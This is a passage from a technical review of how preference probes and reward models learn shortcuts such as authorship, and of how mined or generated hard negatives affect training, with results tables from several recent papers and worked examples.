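where d = h(chosen) − h(rejected) is the difference between the activations of the two responses. The sigmoid is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong outcome. The probe's direction is therefore an average of the difference vectors, in which the pairs that it still misorders count most.

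The two-feature example shows this if each feature's activation is either 1 or 0. When all the weights are zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 for every pair, so training starts in the direction of the plain average difference. That average is 0.90 for lacking the marker and 0.20 for having the quality, a ratio of 4.5 to one. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near this ratio, and without a penalty they reach the seven-to-one ratio calculated earlier, so the marker gets much more weight than the quality in both cases.

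A language model may represent one feature with large changes in its activations and another with small ones. A probe can use the first feature with smaller weights, so the penalty on its weights is smaller. Whether a probe learns authorship therefore depends on how strongly the frozen model represents authorship, as well as on how often authorship matches the preference label.

The equation also shows why matching a feature within each pair may not remove it from the score. Suppose the chosen and rejected captions in each pair have the same length, and one direction in the activations represents length. The difference vector then has no component in that direction, so the pair gives no information about how to weight length. But in Li and colleagues' training, the comparisons between captions of different photographs can still give length a weight.

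About two thirds of the altered captions were the same length as the original, and overall they were about 5% shorter. Yet probe scores correlated with response length at −0.57 on the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The training pairs constrained the weight on length so little that it had opposite signs in two versions of the same model.

The equation describes the exact minimum of the loss with a fixed penalty. Li and colleagues trained their probes with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates and so can reach a different solution. They measured how their probes behaved rather than assuming that the equation described them exactly.

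### How easily can a probe detect authorship?

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) passed Wikipedia texts written by people and by models through Llama 3 8B. They plotted each layer's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The two groups of texts overlapped in the first layer, but a straight line could largely separate them by layer 6 and in later layers. The team found the same pattern in other domains.

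They then used small neural networks to test whether curved boundaries would separate the groups better. The networks did worse as they became more non-linear, both on the kinds of text they were trained on and on new kinds. Using a linear probe therefore doesn't make it harder to separate human from machine text.

Quaremba and colleagues suggest that the separation arises because machine text produces less varied activations than human text. In most of the middle and later layers, its activations concentrate along fewer directions. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the lower variety causes the separation.

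Their detectors closely resemble preference probes. The researchers take the last token's activations in each layer, reduce the 4,096 numbers to 100 and train a logistic regression on the result. One version averages the scores of separate probes for each layer, and the other uses a single probe trained on all the layers. They compared both with 16 existing detectors on four benchmarks, each with four subsets of 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts.

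| Benchmark | What varies | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain | arXiv, Reddit, Yelp, news |
| MultiSocial | Language | English, German, Russian, Chinese |
| RAID | Generator | Cohere, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral |
| TSM | Writing task | Four tasks, including summarisation |

AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probes improved AUC by up to 0.18 on familiar kinds of text and by 0.11 on unfamiliar ones, and they came close to their best performance with 10 to 100 training examples.

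Machine-written text is easier to detect in some domains and tasks than in others. Binoculars, an existing detector that needs no training, scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the four DetectRL domains but only between 0.49 and 0.63 on the four TSM tasks. TextFluoroscopy, an existing detector that needs training, scored above 0.99 on all four DetectRL domains. The strength of the authorship signal in a preference dataset will therefore depend on what the people and models were writing.

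These results apply to preference data with little change. If people wrote every chosen response and a model wrote every rejected one, the preference labels match the labels for a machine-text detector. Maiya and colleagues' supervised preference probes, described earlier, used 5,000 labelled examples. If 100 examples are enough for a probe to detect authorship, a preference dataset of ordinary size has far more than it would need to learn this shortcut.

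Authorship may also be a more stable target than preference. Quaremba and colleagues found that detectors trained on different datasets pointed in similar directions, while Maiya and colleagues' preference probes for different datasets pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The two teams used different models and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Machine style also varies by degree. When Quaremba and colleagues scored texts that AI had edited, more heavily edited texts got higher machine scores. This makes it more likely that samples from one policy differ in how machine-like they look, as in the problem described after the two-feature example. However, the researchers didn't test several answers by one model to the same prompt.

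### A probe trained on human and machine captions

Even if a probe can detect who wrote a response, a probe trained on preferences may not use that information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues kept the human captions from PixMo as the chosen responses but replaced the rejected captions with ones that the policy, a Qwen3-VL model, wrote for the same photographs. They trained the probe on the frozen 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and otherwise kept the method the same.

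On Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark that covers general preferences, reasoning and safety, this probe picked the preferred response in 36.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used it for Best-of-N selection, choosing one of 16 captions for each photograph. In all four tests, the probe's picks mentioned an object absent from the photograph more often than random picks did: 42.2% against 37.0%, 43.2% against 38.4%, 41.4% against 40.6%, and 42.2% against 40.2%.

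Li and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned to tell a human author from a model. This could not directly help it on the benchmark, because models wrote both responses in each pair. But the probe scored 36%, where guessing would score about 50%, so it ranked the worse response higher in nearly two thirds of pairs. If they are right about what it learned, the responses that looked more human to the probe were often the ones the benchmark marked as worse. That could happen if, for example, the better answers were also more polished.

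Li and colleagues trained a second probe on pairs in which the policy wrote the chosen caption and the rejected one was an altered copy of it. This probe scored 68.9% on the benchmark, about as well as one trained on human captions and their altered copies. The failure therefore came from always having human text on one side and machine text on the other, not from machine-written text itself. But the second probe did no better than random selection at picking accurate captions, so avoiding the authorship difference did not make it useful for that task.

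The human and machine captions probably differed in length as well as authorship. PixMo captions average about 150 words, while the 2-billion-parameter policy's captions for another set of photographs averaged 245. If the training pairs had a similar gap, the probe could have learned to favour short captions. But length alone probably doesn't explain the Best-of-N results, because shorter captions have fewer chances to mention absent objects, and the probe's picks mentioned them more often.

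Length could still have affected the 36.0% benchmark score, which includes a safety and bias category that depends heavily on length. Li and colleagues' ordinary probes scored 99.8% in that category with the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% with the 8-billion-parameter one. A very low score there could therefore explain part of the overall result. A more direct test of their explanation would measure how well the probe separates new human captions from new machine-written ones.

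The Best-of-N results also vary. Each test used 500 photographs, so the largest gap is 26 captions and the smallest is only four. All four gaps are in the same direction and average 3.2 percentage points, but Li and colleagues ran each test with one random seed.

The test also covers only photograph descriptions, and the rejected captions came from the same model family as the frozen model that the probe read. That might make authorship easier to detect, although Quaremba and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to detect text from several other models. Huang and Goyal found similar evidence in mathematics, using GSM8K data in which human solutions were always chosen over a model's attempts, but they trained a policy with DPO rather than a probe.

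## How can hard negatives be retrieved from existing text?

A developer can keep authorship from predicting the label by taking both sides of every pair from the same kind of source. If the chosen text is a post from a cooking forum, the rejected text can be another post from that forum. A negative taken from existing text this way is called a mined negative.

Fiction provides another example of what can go wrong when chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. *StoryAlign* (2026) first used human-written stories as the chosen responses and model-written stories as the rejected ones. The resulting reward model averaged below 30% on the paper's own benchmark of story preferences. The researchers suspect that it had learned superficial features of the language instead of story quality, so they switched to chosen stories in which a model continues a human-written opening. Mining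 can fix the same problem by using human text for both responses. Retrieved text also already has the collection's writing style, whereas researchers who generate negatives for search models have to tell the generator to imitate it, as in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026).

### Why random negatives teach little

The simplest mined negative is a random text from the collection, but in nearly every pair, topic alone will then be enough to tell the chosen text from the rejected one. For example, if one forum post in a thousand is about dense sourdough, eight random posts will include one on that topic less than 1% of the time.

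Such pairs soon stop affecting the model, because the Bradley-Terry loss gives little weight to pairs already ordered correctly by a wide gap. A pair with a gap of 6 counts about 200 times less than a pair with equal scores. What the model learns from these pairs also does little to help it rank responses to the same prompt. Those responses are usually all on topic, so a weight on topic adds about the same amount to each score and cancels out.

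In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested how much the choice of wrong answer matters. They fine-tuned two LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B on school science questions from the ARC benchmark, one on correct answers and the other on wrong ones. The combined model, Likra, scores an answer by its log-likelihood under the first adapter minus its log-likelihood under the second. This score has the same form as the log ratio in the previous section, with two language models in place of p and q.

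The wrong answers came from three places. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the near miss "salt water" was another option for the same question. The irrelevant answer "reduce the energy requirements" came from a different science question, and the unrelated answer "is playing the piano" came from a benchmark on another subject.

Likra was most accurate when trained with near misses, reaching 81%, compared with 66% for training on correct answers alone and 60% for the original model. It still reached 70% with unrelated text, so easy negatives helped somewhat. Hamdan and Yuret suggest that wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has, since a few hundred of them can't supply many facts about the test questions.

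The comparison favours near misses to some extent, because every wrong option in the test is also a near miss. If exam writers have habits when they invent wrong options, the second adapter could learn those habits as well. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions with known answers, whereas a preference probe has to learn less clear-cut distinctions.

### Closeness in topic, style and reward

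A negative can be close to the chosen text in topic, style or reward. Two texts are close in topic if they discuss the same subject. Developers usually measure this by comparing the texts' embeddings. Two texts are close in style if they have similar sentence lengths, punctuation and choice of common words. They are close in reward if a person, or a reward model standing in for one, gives them similar scores.

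These measures can give different results. Two posts about sourdough, one terse and one rambling, are close in topic but far apart in style, and a reader may prefer one of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* that semantic similarity search finds texts on related topics but doesn't necessarily capture a user's style. A developer who wants to control both topic and style has to measure them separately.

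Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, define hardness as closeness in reward. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts with one preferred response and a set of rejected responses to the same prompt. It gives each rejected response y the weight

q(x, y) = e^(γ r(x, y)) / (sum of e^(γ r) over all the rejected responses)

where r is an estimated reward and γ controls how strongly the weighting favours high-scoring responses. To save computation, the method samples only one rejected response per prompt at each step, using these weights as probabilities. For three rejected responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are as follows.

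| γ | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Zou and colleagues introduce γ as a number above 1, but in their experiments they raise it in stages from −5 to 5, so training starts with the easiest rejected responses and ends with the hardest.

They tested the method by training Llama 3 8B policies, with 100 extra machine-written responses per prompt and a separate reward model to score them. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, they compared it with ordinary DPO, which pairs the best response with the worst. Overlap with the preferred answers (a BLEU score of 0.232 against 0.230) and average reward (0.430 against 0.431) barely changed, but the margin between preferred and rejected responses rose from 0.35 to 2.72.

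The margin is a weak sign of quality, because it comes from the trained policy's own implicit reward and the loss is designed to widen it, but other evaluations also favoured the method. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 for Hard Preference Sampling and 3.82 for DPO. With a Qwen 2.5 model as the judge, the new method won 59% of comparisons of HH-RLHF answers, DPO won 14%, and the rest were ties. Since the method changes both the difficulty of the negatives and the order in which training uses them, these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from hardness alone.

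Pairs that are close in reward also tend to have noisy labels. If the true reward gap between two responses is only 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer the lower-reward one 45% of the time. Xiao and colleagues' policies also did worst with such pairs. The aim is therefore to mine negatives that are close to the chosen response in topic but not in reward.

### Finding texts on the same topic in a different style

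Suppose a developer wants a probe to learn which style of writing a reader likes, and has a set of posts that the reader saved. The negatives should discuss the same subjects in other styles. One procedure is:

1. Embed the chosen text with a model that represents meaning.
2. Retrieve the nearest texts, perhaps 50, from a collection of the same source type: the same kind of site, roughly the same years and the same kind of author.
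3. Remove duplicates, other texts by the same author, and anything the reader is known to like.
4. Score each remaining text for style, separately from topic.
5. Keep the texts that are least similar to the chosen one in style.
6. Match length and format, so that headings, lists or word counts don't reveal the label.

The years in step 2 matter because recent web pages may contain machine-written text. If the saved posts are old and the collection is new, authorship could again become a shortcut, even though no one deliberately generated negatives.

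For step 4, a developer can count function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", whose frequency depends more on a writer's habits than on the subject. Average sentence length and punctuation are also easy to measure. The developer could instead use an authorship embedding, from a model trained to place texts by the same writer near each other. The embedding may partly reflect topic, since many writers return to the same subjects. Retrieving by topic first reduces this problem, because the remaining candidates differ less in subject.

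Suppose the reader saved a 120-word post about why sourdough comes out dense. The post has short sentences and few commas, and it uses "you" often. The developer measures these three features in standard deviations from the collection's average, which gives the post the values (−1, −1, 1). Style similarity is the cosine between two such lists, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the lists' vector lengths. A cosine of 1 means that two texts depart from the average in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. The table lists the style values in the same order.

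| Candidate | Topic similarity | Style values | Style similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the same post on another page | 0.98 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1.00 | Remove as a duplicate |
| B: another terse post on dense loaves | 0.86 | (−1, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.94 | Reject as too similar in style |
| C: a rambling post on dense loaves | 0.83 | (1, 1.5, −0.5) | −0.93 | Keep |
| D: a rambling post on bicycle brakes | 0.18 | (1.5, 1, −1) | −0.98 | Exclude by topic |

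For candidate C, multiplying and adding gives −1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −3. The two lists have lengths of 1.73 and 1.87, so the similarity is −3 / 3.24, or −0.93. If C has 131 words, it also passes a rule that allows a 20% difference in word count.

The order of the steps matters. A search on style alone would choose candidate D, which has the least similar style, and the probe could then separate the pair by topic, since only one text is about bread. A search on topic alone would choose A, and the probe would learn nothing from the pair. Even without A, that search would choose B, which is closer to the chosen post than C in both topic and style, so the probe would have little difference in style to learn from.

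### No one rejected the retrieved text

The reader in the example never saw candidate C and might have liked it at least as much as the post they saved, which would make C a false negative. Step 3 can remove only detectable false negatives, such as duplicates and other saved posts.

If the reader would have preferred the retrieved text in 30% of these pairs, the procedure would still label the saved text as chosen in every pair. As the log ratio in the previous section implies, the score would then reflect how typical a text is of the saved posts compared with the retrieved ones, which may be a poor guide to how much the reader likes it. Asking the reader which text they prefer in a sample of the pairs would provide an estimate of the error rate.

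Choosing negatives for their different style also partly determines what the probe learns. If all the saved posts have short sentences, step 5 will favour negatives with long ones, and the probe will learn to prefer short sentences whether or not that is why the reader saved the posts. If some saved posts have short sentences and others have long ones, the differences in sentence length will largely cancel. The procedure therefore exaggerates any feature that the saved posts share and the style score measures. This helps if the shared features reflect the reader's taste, but if they come from something else, such as the house style of one website, the probe learns a new shortcut.

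Matching topic, length and format also makes pairs harder for the model to judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative writing, in English and Chinese, in which both texts are factually accurate, grammatical and similar in length. Standard reward models that output a score predicted the human preferences at close to chance, and models that write out an assessment were 30% more accurate. These were existing reward models, so the result doesn't show what new training data could achieve, but it suggests that low accuracy on well-matched pairs is no reason to go back to easier ones.

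The procedure suits a preference about style. If the target is accuracy, the developer needs to match the style and vary the content instead. *Anyprefer* (2025) gives an example in its prompt for rating pairs, where the chosen answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and a good negative is "The capital of France is London". "France is a country in Europe" is a poor negative because it drifts from the topic, and "Capital France London is" is poor because both the fact and the grammar are wrong. Searching existing text rarely finds a sentence that differs from the chosen one only by a single wrong fact, although the wrong options in exam questions come close.

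### Continuations from the same web pages

Fan and colleagues train reward models to recognise the true continuation of a web passage, and they get close negatives without running a search. They join mathematical web pages into one stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prompt and the other 1,024 are the chosen response. For each prompt, the continuations from the other chunks in the batch are the rejected responses, so a batch of 32 chunks provides 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons.

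Many chunks in a batch come from the same document, which makes some negatives very hard. A later part of the same page usually has the same author, subject and layout as the true continuation. It can also be a false negative. For example, one sample page from the training data lists exercises about the dimensions of boxes, and many of them could follow equally well.

The team trained reward models on 11 million tokens of this text, with no human labels, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of general preferences. The table shows how many percentage points a Llama 3.2 3B model gained over its untrained starting point.

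| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Batches of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batches of 32 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Splits only between sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The best setting allowed splits between prompt and continuation in the middle of a sentence. When the researchers allowed splits only between sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to easier negatives, because the rule discards many chunks and leaves batches of passages from unrelated pages.

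That explanation fits the other evidence for hard negatives, but the two settings differ in more than hardness. Splitting text only at sentence boundaries also changes which text remains and how long the pieces are. When a split falls mid-sentence, the model can use grammar to find the right continuation, which might make some comparisons easier.

The table also reports each model's peak during training, so the columns can come from different points in training, and choosing the peak on the test benchmark somewhat inflates every figure. The smallest gains could easily be noise, because the untrained model averaged about 26% across five random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%.

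The reward models were less impressive as a training signal for a policy. Fan and colleagues used one based on Qwen 2.5 7B to train Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. It rose to 39.9% when they used the same Qwen network before any reward training, so learning from web continuations accounts for about 2 of the 15 points. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.3% with the reward model and to 81.2% with the network that had no reward training.

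### Negatives from other users

Negatives can also be mined from personalisation data, where one user's writing or profile can be a negative for another user. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short profile of a user from their past activity. A second language model uses the profile to rank the user's later activity among items from other users. It also uses one of those later items to rank the user's profile among other users' profiles. The first model receives a higher reward when these rankings are better.

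If the negatives are profiles of random users, a materials chemist's profile might be compared with that of a specialist in language models, and the judge could tell them apart even if the profile weren't very good. A version called BUMP+ therefore takes some of the negatives from the users whose histories have the most similar embeddings. The same model writes all the profiles, so a profile's source can't predict its label.

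Ju and colleagues varied how many of the eight negatives they mined, and drew the rest at random. They then gave the profiles to another model and measured its performance on LaMP, a set of personalisation tasks. Four of the results are below, with the random-only version in the first column.

| Task | No mined negatives | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, accuracy (%) | 80.9 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
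| LaMP-2, accuracy (%) | 89.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| LaMP-3, average error in ratings (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.215 |
| LaMP-7, overlap with the user's text (ROUGE-L) | 0.477 | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.481 |

The gains are small, and on LaMP-1 the mined negatives did worse than random ones. Results did not improve between four and six. Ju and colleagues suspect that further mining adds noise, since similar embeddings are only a rough sign that the judge will confuse two users. BUMP+ also changes how the other half of the reward selects the user's own items, so the similar profiles may not account for all of the gains.

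Adding more random negatives didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy on LaMP-1 was 79.6% with four negatives, 80.9% with eight and 79.1% with sixteen. Larger batches helped Fan and colleagues, whose reward model scores each text separately. But Ju and colleagues' judge has to rank the whole list at once, and it becomes unreliable when the list is long.

Chen and colleagues take negatives from other users without matching the topic. Their method, GLASS, personalises a model's writing by adding vectors to its activations. To build a vector, they record the model's activations on a text the user wrote for a prompt, with similar examples from the user's history in the context. For the negative, they put random examples from other users in the context, have the model write its own answer to the same prompt and record those activations. The vector is the average difference between the two sets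 of activations.

The model therefore generates the negative, using the other users' texts only as examples. The negative answers the same prompt as the positive, which limits the difference in topic. But because people wrote all the positive texts and a model wrote all the negative ones, the average difference will include general differences between human and machine writing as well as the user's own style. The positive run also has a separate vector for the user added to it, which the negative run lacks.

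Removing these vectors lowered the ROUGE-L overlap between generated and real headlines from 0.164 to 0.155, so the vectors help. As with the CARD method described earlier, the score doesn't show whether they personalize the headlines or just make them more like human writing in general.

A second experiment by the same team supports matching topic and length. They introduced large differences in topic or length between the positive and negative examples, then measured how much the generated headlines got worse. Quality fell more with style vectors from ordinary activations than with vectors from a sparse autoencoder. Unmatched topics can evidently affect a vector meant to measure style, and a linear probe on ordinary activations is vulnerable to the same problem.

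### Evidence for the full procedure

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) provides the closest controlled comparison. It trains an embedding model to place texts with the same stance close together. GPT-4o wrote a matching text and an opposing text for each of 2,000 statements. A hard negative reverses the statement's stance but keeps most of its words (average word overlap 0.70), while an easy negative reverses the stance in different words (0.12). Hard positives express the same stance in new words, and easy positives nearly repeat the original.

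| Positive | Negative | Accuracy on hard examples (%) | Accuracy on natural examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| Easy | Hard | 78.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard | Easy | 74.1 | 66.0 |

The figures are averages over five random seeds. Training on hard negatives alone gave nearly the same result on hard examples as training on both hard negatives and hard positives. The differences were much smaller on natural examples, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from training on the same kind of text as the test.

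This experiment varies stance and keeps the wording nearly constant, unlike the procedure above, which varies style within a topic. The experiment also used generated text and trained an embedding model instead of a preference probe. No one seems to have published a controlled test of the full procedure on preference probes. Such a test would pair the same chosen texts with four sets of negatives: random texts, texts matched only on topic, texts selected only for a different style, and texts that match on topic and differ in style. Researchers would then check each probe against people's choices between new texts from the same source.

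## What happens when generated negatives are used in practice?

When a collection has no text that is similar to the chosen response but worse, a developer can ask a language model to write one. The most detailed evidence on the results of doing this comes from search. A retriever, the model that finds documents for a query, learns from a relevant document and several irrelevant ones, much as a reward model learns from chosen and rejected responses.

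### Generated negatives in search models

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as a retriever. It converts the query and each document into embeddings and scores the document by the cosine similarity between them. The loss for one query is

loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over all the negatives)]

where s⁺ is the relevant document's score, s⁻ is a negative's score, and τ is a constant, here 0.05. With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score gap divided by τ. The main difference from a probe is that training changes the whole model.

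The team trained on roughly 10,000 queries from each of four datasets: mMARCO-zh (Chinese web search), HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The mined negatives for each query were the 15 irrelevant documents that a keyword search ranked highest. For the generated negatives, a commercial language model wrote up to 15 texts based on the query and the relevant document. The table gives NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of a retriever's first ten results, up to a maximum of 100.

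| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated only, simple prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Generated only, improved prompt | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated, simple prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| CausalNeg (15 mined and 3 generated) | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

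Training on generated negatives alone failed almost completely. Mixing them with mined negatives is closer to what a developer would try, and the results are more informative. Adding three generated negatives to the 15 mined ones lowered the retriever's score by 2.82 points on Natural Questions and 3.59 on TriviaQA. The half-point changes on the other two datasets could be noise, since the paper gives only one figure for each setting.

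### Why the generated negatives failed

The researchers found two problems. Many of the generated texts were poor negatives, and the retriever could recognise the generated texts by their origin.

The team took 2,000 mMARCO-zh queries, embedded all the documents with an existing model and clustered the embeddings. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. Queries, relevant documents and mined negatives never formed clusters of their own. The problem came more from the randomness of generation than from particular queries. Over three runs, 1,085 queries had a negative in such a cluster in at least one run, but only 281 did in all three.

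A language model then rated 88.8% of the isolated texts as generic, compared with 63.8% of the other generated negatives. The better negatives more often contained a specific error, such as the wrong person or date. A vague text is easy to reject because it doesn't come close to answering the query.

Evidence for the second problem appeared during training on the mixture. The loss weights each negative according to how highly the retriever scores it. At the start, a generated negative had 1.34 times the weight of a mined one. By the last checkpoint, it had less than 0.5% of a mined one's weight, because the retriever had learned to score the generated texts low.

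The researchers also compared gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each text would make to the model. Training raises the relevant document's score and lowers the negatives' scores, so their gradients should point in roughly opposite directions. The cosine between the gradients of the relevant documents and the generated negatives went from −0.73 to −0.24, so the two became less opposed. Meanwhile, the generated negatives' gradients grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of the mined negatives' gradients. The researchers conclude that the generated texts kept pushing the model towards detecting their source.

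The figures on gradient size are hard to interpret. If they include the loss weights, a generated negative's gradient before weighting must have been about 300 times the size of a mined one's, which seems unlikely. If they leave the weights out, the generated negatives had little influence by the end, and most of the harm must have happened earlier. In another comparison in the same paper, the size ratio for the mixture was only 0.58. The fall in weight is good evidence that the generated negatives became easy, but the gradient sizes are weaker evidence that they kept doing harm.

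### Other explanations for the near-zero scores

On Natural Questions, the retriever trained only on simple generated negatives had a recall of 0.03%. Ranking the 100,000 test documents at random would give about 0.01%. A source shortcut would produce this kind of failure, because a retriever that learns only to reject machine-written text has no basis for ranking a collection that contains none.

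But the generated-only runs also never required the retriever to tell one real document from another. That may be why it failed, since even 15 random documents from the collection were enough to reach 76.70. Poor content could have contributed too. If most of the generated negatives were vague, the retriever could have learned to reject vague text regardless of who wrote it.

The improved prompt reduced the vagueness and cut the share of isolated negatives from 24% to 3%, but the score on Natural Questions rose only to 0.05, so content can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't separate the other two causes. Having the same language model rewrite the relevant documents as well would test the effect of authorship, because authorship would no longer predict relevance but the retriever would still be trained without negatives from the collection. Adding one random real document to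 each set of generated negatives would test the effect of the missing comparisons.

The near-zero scores are thus a poor estimate of the damage source artifacts do by themselves. The losses of about three points in the mixture are a better estimate, although some of that damage may come from poor content. All the experiments used one small base model.

### How CausalNeg repairs the negatives

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* proposes CausalNeg, a method that changes both the generated texts and the training. It treats relevance as a list of requirements for a document, and each negative should violate exactly one. A language model first lists what makes the relevant document answer the query, then plans how to break one of those requirements. For a query about what an enzyme does, the negative could describe a related enzyme, or the same enzyme's structure instead of its function. For a query about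 2019, it could describe 2017.

Finally, the model writes the negative. Its prompt includes three mined negatives and instructions to rewrite one of them where possible, keeping its style and noise. Much of the generated text should therefore be adapted from real documents in the collection, which probably makes it harder to recognize as machine-written.

CausalNeg also adds a penalty called query-view entropy maximisation to the loss. A softmax turns the similarities between the query and all 18 negatives into probabilities. One part of the penalty keeps the combined probability of the three generated negatives near 3/18, their share of the negatives. This discourages the retriever from placing all the generated texts much closer to the query, or much further from it, than the mined ones.

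The other part increases the entropy of the probabilities among the generated negatives. The researchers say that this spreads the texts across a range of similarities, but the formula favors equal similarities, because they give equal probabilities and therefore the highest entropy. With the paper's temperature of 0.1, three texts with the same similarity have an entropy of 1.10, while similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give only 0.83. Any benefit therefore more plausibly comes from keeping the combined probability near 3/18. Both parts make it harder to infer a text's source from its similarity to the query, but neither removes authorship from the embeddings.

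The researchers tested the parts separately on TriviaQA.

| Training on TriviaQA | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Mined negatives only | 56.75 |
| Mined and simple generated negatives | 53.16 |
| The same mixture with the penalty | 57.11 |
| Mined and improved generated negatives, no penalty | 57.61 |
| Full CausalNeg | 59.02 |

Either change alone undid the damage, but the generated negatives then added less than a point to the score from mined negatives alone. With both changes, they added 2.27 points. Using ten generated negatives per query instead of three raised the score to 60.65. Generated negatives can clearly help, but their average gain over mining in the main comparison was 1.90 points, which is modest for a process that needs two calls to a strong language model for every query.

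### When human-written pairs favour machine text

A retriever can also learn a bias about authorship when people wrote both sides of its training data. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on 14 datasets in which each human passage has a machine-written version with the same meaning. They measured the share of human passages among the top five results minus the share of machine-written ones, giving higher positions more weight. The score runs from −1 (all five machine-written) to 1 (all five human-written).

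Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Retrievers trained in other ways had mixed preferences. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three retrievers that had not used relevance labels on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries with passages that people marked as relevant. After this, scores moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 combinations.

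The likely cause is that passages marked relevant tend to be more polished than the rest of the collection, and their words are easier for a language model to predict. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same way. The gap in predictability was about 0.21 standard deviations between relevant passages and the rest, and 0.27 between machine-written and human-written passages. A retriever that learns to favour polished passages will therefore also favour machine-written ones.

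Predictability itself explains only a small part of this. Its correlation with the five retrievers' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03, so it accounts for at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation. More general evidence comes from the embeddings, where, for most datasets, the average change from an irrelevant to a relevant passage points in a similar direction to the average change from human to machine text.

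To test the cause, Huang and colleagues trained a retriever four times and changed only the negatives.

| Negatives | Preference between human and machine text | Search quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other queries in the batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Passages mined from those relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Batch negatives plus one mined from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
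| One mined from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |

The retriever learned a strong bias towards machine text when its negatives were mined from the whole collection, but not when they were mined from passages relevant to other queries, because positives and negatives then came from the same polished group. Mining itself therefore did not cause the bias, but mining human-written negatives was not enough to prevent it when they came from a different group from the positives.

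Some preference remained on a set of biomedical papers about COVID-19, where the score was still −0.158 with negatives mined from the polished group. Search quality was also slightly lower than with the usual combination of batch and mined negatives. Huang and colleagues note that changing the negatives can also change how hard they are and how closely they match the topic, so polish may not explain the whole effect.

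The same problem could affect the mining procedure in the previous section. If a reader's saved posts are more polished than the average forum post, a probe trained with negatives from the whole forum will learn to score polished posts higher. Posts that other readers saved would match the reader's saved posts more closely. Whether the developer should use them as negatives depends on what the probe is meant to measure. Polish has little to do with whether a passage answers a query, but it may be part of what a reader likes about a post.

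### When a fixed source rule works

In some successful datasets, one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through preference training. For each prompt, a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected response, and nobody compared the two. The table shows the results after DPO.

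| Source of the pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
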